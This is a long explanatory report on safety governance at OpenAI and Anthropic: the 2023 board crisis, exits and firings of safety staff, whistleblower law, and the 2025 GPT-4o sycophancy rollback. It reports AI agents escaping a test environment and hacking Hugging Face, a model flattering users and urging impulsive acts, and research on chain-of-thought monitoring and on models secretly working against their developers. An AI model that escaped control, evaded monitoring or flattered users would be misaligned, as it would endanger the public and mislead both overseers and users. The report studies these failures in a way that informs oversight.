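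OpenAI has not published the full findings. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal. It is also unclear which of the directors' examples the lawyers checked, whether they judged any of Altman's statements false, and whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped a review it should have had. "Did not mandate removal" is weak exoneration, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss anyone, and a board may have good reasons to do so without being obliged to. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and the evidence does not show that they steered the review, but a harsher finding would have called into question the deal that appointed them.

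### How the case ended

The trial did not settle which account was right. Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, Fortune (2026) reported. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists cut-off dates for the three claims between August 2021 and August 2022, so the jurors did not have to judge the events of November 2023.

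Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, warns against reading the result as a judicial endorsement of OpenAI's commercial turn. Musk promised to appeal, and his lawyers asked for an immediate final judgment on these claims so he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. By August the judge had not issued one. Antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing, alongside court-ordered mediation. The testimony is sworn and partly cross-examined, so it is better evidence than the 2023 press leaks, but no court has made findings on it.

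### Why no test of a model could have found this

Even if OpenAI had applied all of the 2011 bank guidance to GPT-4 Turbo and the results had been perfect, they would not have shown whether Altman had described the review process accurately to his directors, or how many employees would follow him to Microsoft, because neither is a property of the model. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, made a related point at the trial. They asked him to assume that their version of events was true, and he said that on that assumption the board could not accept false statements about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe.

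Other, simple checks could have found the problem. Anyone with access to both could have compared the list of released models with the Deployment Safety Board's approvals. Before voting, the directors could have asked what Microsoft would do the next morning and what each employee stood to lose or gain by leaving. The board also lacked what bank supervisors called effective challenge. OpenAI's three outside directors were independent and had the legal authority to act, but when they did, nobody else in the company had a reason to go along.

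### An ordinary failure or a broken safety control

Specialists in corporate governance mostly saw ordinary incompetence. The experts MacLellan interviewed criticised the board for being small and inexperienced, for not telling its chairman about the vote, for announcing the decision clumsily on a Friday afternoon and for not telling investors beforehand. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. On this view OpenAI's mission had little to do with the crisis, because any board would have been in trouble if it removed a popular chief executive without evidence it could show, a prepared successor or any warning to its largest backer.

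On the other view, the board existed so that somebody without a financial interest could stop the company, and it lost in five days the first time it tried to overrule the chief executive. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, describes the nonprofit board as entirely subordinate to Altman, and Altman as subordinate to the investors who restored him. That goes too far, since nobody has shown that the investors dictated OpenAI's decisions afterwards. But it is hard to dispute that directors now knew what would happen if they dismissed the chief executive.

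WilmerHale's finding that product safety concerns did not prompt the firing is the best evidence for the ordinary view, but it concerns only the board's motive. The board could not make the dismissal last, and its power to remove the chief executive would have been no more use in a safety dispute. A better objection is that the directors were poorly prepared, since a well-prepared board might have kept the staff. But Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and Sutskever had compiled it. Both believed it, yet they backed his return because they feared for the company. More openness might have won over some of their colleagues, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have remained. Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly, though it would have struggled anyway because of these incentives. The crisis seems to have exposed, rather than caused, the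 failure of a control that had stopped working when the company took on investors and gave its staff shares.

### Governance since the crisis

OpenAI's repairs in March 2024 mostly addressed the ordinary failure. Altman rejoined the board with three new directors who had run or advised large organisations. The board also adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried that the directors who came in after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. (Her departure was one of many among safety staff.)

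In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release. This power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it may be easier to use. A delayed release costs money and annoys people, but it does not give 700 employees a reason to threaten to resign, as Altman's dismissal did.

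OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and dropped its cap on profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and holds a stake that OpenAI's lawyer put at about $200 billion during the trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change because they oversee charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on charitable assets and safety. Delaware set more specific conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters. The safety committee stays with the Foundation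 and can halt a release, and its chairman may not sit on the company's board.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company still have almost the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts 11 directors at the Foundation, of whom only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, do not also sit on the company's board. California had required OpenAI to add one such director within a year, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. Critics call the overlap a structural conflict of interest because the nine shared directors must put the mission first in one meeting and weigh investors' returns in another. In 2023 the outside directors were independent, but they had poor information and no leverage. Directors who sit on both boards should know more about the company, but they have less reason to object to what they learn.

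Both states have since reopened the matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving the restructuring. Before California sued on 16 November, OpenAI had called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. Bonta blamed "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs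 of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose control of the company was one of the conditions California had accepted a year earlier.

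## Departures and dismissals of safety staff, 2024 to 2026

In July 2023, four months before its board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who would later vote to dismiss Altman, and Jan Leike, a researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its existing computing power and hoped to solve the problem within four years, according to Fortune (2024). The promise mattered because the team competed with product teams for the chips it needed to train and test models.

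Both leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote a warm farewell, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. In posts reprinted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

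People who knew the team told reporters that it never came close to getting the promised 20%. The promise could be read as 20% of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, which would be only 2% of a stock ten times as large. But Leike's complaint that he couldn't get the research done doesn't depend on how anyone reads the promise.

OpenAI closed the team that same week and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. This is a reasonable argument, since researchers who work beside the people building a model may see its problems sooner. But a scattered team has no leader who can complain publicly about its budget.

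The people who took over did not stay long. John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment work, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety, left in November. OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Its first head moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor did the same in spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said then that several teams now shared the work under an internal Safety Advisory Group with a rotating chair. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

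Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his view that AI companies in general, not just OpenAI, have reasons to cut corners, because their private interests differ from society's and nobody can easily verify how safe they are. He thought regulation could help.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In the week that Leike left, the news site Vox explained why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Part of their pay was equity, which they earned over several years. When they left, they received an agreement not to disparage the company, and they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign it or later broke it. Vox's sources said this could mean millions of dollars for many of them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed but said it had never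 taken back anyone's shares. Even if that is true, the threat of losing equity could still have kept former employees quiet.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, with his signature on them, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Within days the company told former employees it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

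Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, had already refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He had quit in April because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about came from legal activity. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent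 expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

This last request is the hardest to accept. A company that expects its safety staff to publish its secrets may stop sharing secrets with them, and the people who look for danger would then know less. The signatories tried to limit the problem by making publication a last resort and accepting that staff should protect trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter didn't settle how much a safety researcher may tell an outsider, and two years later OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute over that question.

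### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company since its founding in 2021, and for several years few people left it in protest. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, was an early exception. He resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, rather than on safety. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

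Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out the argument more fully. Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

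Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said the risk from current models was low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. Amodei added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry.

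Some people suspected a stunt, since Anthropic was about to go public and talk of danger makes its products seem powerful. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) answers that banks preparing a share sale don't want the company's own alignment lead to say it has no plan. That seems right, and a company that recruits people because they fear AI will sometimes lose one because of that fear.

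### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three wanted models' reasoning to stay readable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may perform better but leaves researchers less to check. Before joining OpenAI, the three helped write a 2025 paper, with colleagues from several companies, that urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models.

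The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the less readable designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit examining how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

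On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, managers dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

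The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, each say they were given a different reason. Korbak says he was told only that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, and that he received no details and nothing in writing, although "talking to METR was my job". *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that he called the grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concern in writing. Wang says managers accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost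 a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in a note on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. They denied that the researchers were dismissed for raising concerns, and said they had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed with the researchers that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models. The company was not more specific about its reasons, according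 to the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI had grounds to take leaks seriously. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Self-deleting messages also destroy the record that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this work, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The company's case is weakest on Wang, because a spokeswoman later said it had no problem with the email access itself, so the actual offence is unexplained. There may have been a real breach, but outsiders have no reason to give it much weight while OpenAI won't describe it.

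The motive for the dismissals may never become clear, but their effect on the remaining staff depends less on the motive than on what those staff believe could get them dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni made this argument to OpenAI's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, writing that if conduct that was normal last month is grounds for dismissal now, nobody knows where the line is. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, though he is not a neutral witness and fear is hard to measure. He suggests clear written rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which OpenAI would lose very little by adopting even if it was right about all three.

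The case resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that managers told him his memo to the board about weak security was part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it. Wang alluded to such cases when she wrote that the three were not the first. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

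### What a departure is evidence of

Some turnover is normal, so departures of safety staff need to be compared with the usual rate. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated the following year that 67% of OpenAI's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic. A company that keeps 67% over two years loses about 18% of its staff each year, or roughly 12% in eight months. At that rate, about four of the 30 safety researchers would have left between January and August, but Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures.

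The gap is large, but the man who made the count had quit in protest, and he decided who belonged in the group. The closure of one team also accounts for several of the exits. A narrower count in Transformer gave a similar result. Of ten researchers and managers who had contributed to a Superalignment announcement in December 2023, three were still at OpenAI five months later.

Even accurate numbers would not show why people left, and the public mostly hears from people who have left. Current employees risk their jobs and equity if they criticise the company, and they are bound by confidentiality. Suppose two companies each employ 50 safety researchers. At the first, which has a good culture, 10% leave each year and one leaver in ten criticises the company, which makes about one critic every two years. At the second, 20% leave each year and half of them criticise the company, which makes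 five critics a year. If the second company then makes its leavers sign agreements that silence nine out of ten critics, it also produces about one every two years, and outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart. The shortage of public critics at OpenAI before May 2024 was therefore weak evidence that staff were content.

Departures also distort what a company learns from its remaining staff. A survey will probably show a happier team after the unhappiest people have left. Transformer reported that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, appeared not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. All four had left by May 2024, so the company had lost some of the people most likely to oppose the chief executive.

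Some employees speak out while still employed. Hubinger did, as did another current Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The petition is better evidence of employee opinion than any single resignation, though it includes only people willing to give their names.

Departing employees' statements also vary in value as evidence. Sutskever's kind farewell looks much less reassuring given his later testimony about Altman's honesty. Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful because OpenAI could publish its records of who used which chips. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to be free to speak, so his sincerity is hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong. Coxon's warning was mainly a forecast about the technology, and is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats staff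 who raise problems. Better evidence of that would have to come from someone who can question the people who stayed.

### How nuclear regulators and bank supervisors assess culture

Nuclear engineers began to talk about "safety culture" after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency used the phrase that year in its review of the accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority and ensure each safety issue gets the attention it deserves. In 1986 the group had mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems. In 1992 it put more weight on the reactor's design and also criticised the designers and regulators.

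American nuclear regulators had defined safety culture, but they began inspecting it only after a near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operator had put off a shutdown for inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then added safety culture to its routine oversight, and it expects an independent assessment when a plant's performance falls far enough. Assessors run an anonymous survey, interview staff alone and in groups, watch meetings, and check which problems workers have reported and how long managers took to fix them. They compare these sources because any one of them can mislead. For example, a department that logs no problems for a year may have none, or its workers may be afraid to report them, and the interviews help to show which.

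The commission can also act when staff are afraid to raise safety concerns, without first proving that a manager punished a particular person. In March 2016 it sent a "chilled work environment" letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority because operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise such concerns. No AI regulator has a comparable procedure for deciding whether Korbak is right about his former colleagues.

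Bank supervisors began examining culture after the 2008 financial crisis. From about 2011, psychologists working for the Dutch central bank surveyed bank staff, interviewed directors and sat in on board meetings to see how decisions were made and challenged. In Australia, the banking regulator appointed a panel to examine Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals. The panel reported in 2018 that financial success had made the bank less alert and that it was slow to escalate and fix problems. The regulator added A$1 billion to the capital the bank had to hold until it fixed them. This shows that culture is concrete enough to regulate, at least in an organisation already in visible trouble. It is less clear that such reviews find a bad culture early, because supervisors usually look hardest after something has gone wrong.

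### Attempts at AI companies

Outsiders have made a few partial attempts to assess whether employees at AI companies can raise concerns. WilmerHale reviewed OpenAI after its board crisis, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, includes whistleblowing policies in its safety grades for AI companies. In summer 2025 it found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. Published policies are easy to grade, but they give little evidence of whether employees feel safe using them.

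Embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a company, are the closest thing to an inspection. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except on topics such as the design of its models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic.

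These assessors mainly study models. Apollo, for example, has a team of six testing for four months whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo's terms would make a study of culture difficult, because it may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule is sensible for technical claims, which can be checked against data, but the evidence in a culture assessment is what employees say, and a company is unlikely to confirm that its staff are afraid of it.

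### What whistleblower law covers

California has the most specific law in force for AI staff. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section, reproduced on FindLaw, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Companies may not retaliate or enforce contracts that prevent such reports, a ban that would cover exit agreements like OpenAI's.

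Companies with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must also brief directors and officers every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. This gives boards a record of escalated concerns like the one a nuclear assessor would read, although the law doesn't require them to show it to anyone outside the company.

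Under the law, an employee first has to show that protected activity probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. In a case like that of October 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on an undescribed breach of trust. But the three researchers might not be able to show that their activity was protected. METR and Redwood are not among the recipients listed in the law, so this section does not protect conversations with them. The researchers' warnings to managers might qualify if a court accepted that the loss of readable reasoning was a specific and substantial danger.

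SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI system that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists other gaps. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the testing, and it is unclear how many employees it covers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, but up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. The employee can also sue. Early drafts protected more people, according to San Francisco Public Press. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that much now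 depends on how the state interprets the text.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of any law to the authorities. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so the whistleblower law now also protects staff who report such statements. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it also protects contractors and whistleblowers' relatives. Illinois passed its own AI safety law in July 2026, which includes protection for employees, but it takes effect only in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

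The single-incident requirement matters most for harm to users. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of deaths, at different times and in different ways, without meeting the definition. SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule would therefore not protect an employee who saw that a chatbot was worsening some users' mental health, one conversation at a time. The employee could use the general law only by pointing to a law that the company had probably broken. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, might cover such a case because it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger to public safety. It would also protect contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower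 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

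## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI employees tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and some felt that the new version was off. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April anyway, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users to an absurd degree. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

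OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from the end of April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback but gives little detail, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, covers both the training and the release review. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

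### From release to rollback

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had already changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since launching it in May 2024, and expected this update to be fairly subtle. Engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. Staff called the winning version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

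The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

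OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced responses. That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described in a post as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the flattery.

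### How a thumbs-up trains flattery

OpenAI starts from a base model and trains it on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and a small adjustment makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

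An example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. A user asks about the cereal café, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. OpenAI's main reward signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the thumbs signal has weight 1 − w, then

candid answer's lead = 0.3w − 0.5(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.5

At w = 0.80, the candid answer leads the flattering one by 0.14. Three teams then each propose a change that improves something else but also lowers w by 0.08. One change cuts the lead to 0.076 and two cut it to 0.012, so the candid answer still wins in any test of one or two changes. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.052.

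A lead that small matters because its effect compounds over repeated rounds of training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e raised to the power of its lead. If a model starts out flattering 10% of the time, after 100 rounds it would do so about 3% of the time with two of the changes and about 95% of the time with all three.

The real update was more complicated, and OpenAI has not published its weights, but the company's early assessment was similar. OpenAI said the changes, which also covered memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more bluntly that the training put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

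OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually marks a real mistake, but a thumbs-up reflects how the user feels in the moment. A café owner who follows the model's bad advice learns that it was bad only when the café fails months later, and the feedback buttons don't capture that outcome. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) makes the same argument about short-term evaluations in general, and adds that emotional support can become endorsement of whatever the user believes.

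*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) had described this route years earlier. (Sharma and Korbak are the researchers who later left Anthropic and OpenAI.) The paper explained that companies train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will choose, then train the chatbot to score well on it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the 2023 paper found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

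Newer evidence makes this explanation less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, compared how often people preferred the more and the less agreeable of two answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers, and only 1.5 in a set collected from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, people chose the more agreeable answer more often on Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, and less often in the five-country data, by 2.3 points. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's visitors are the closest to ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs button, so the study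 is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, though it weakens the idea that human feedback always rewards flattery.

A company can also train a model to flatter without involving any users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write marking schemes for agreeable-sounding values, the scheme for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They trained a small model on each scheme in 20 pairs, where one scheme favoured a value and the other favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the favourable schemes agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The effect was modest but appeared in all 20 pairs.

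User memory may add to sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made it worse but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In the Meta study, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by about 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the size of the effect among real users is uncertain.

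Models may sometimes agree with users for reasons unrelated to approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also defer to other sources in a conversation, and that when the user and an outside source support different wrong answers, models follow the outside source more often. This could explain why a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, but it doesn't explain well why a model would praise a soggy cereal café, since the user had not claimed it was a good idea.

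### What the release review missed

OpenAI's review had four main parts. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users but also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

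The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B testers seemed to like HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers were also more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the review measured it. The company was researching emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for emotional support that crowds out other people or duties, but the review did not yet cover it.

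Only the vibe check produced a warning, and accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Employees who spoke to the Times said the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and the formal review recorded only a complaint about tone. In either case, the company gave more weight to the good numbers than to the team's unease.

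The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI judged the update partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used in training, whereas a bank back-tests a credit model on new loans. A model trained on approval should get high ratings whether or not its answers are good, so the A/B test could not show whether approval meant quality.

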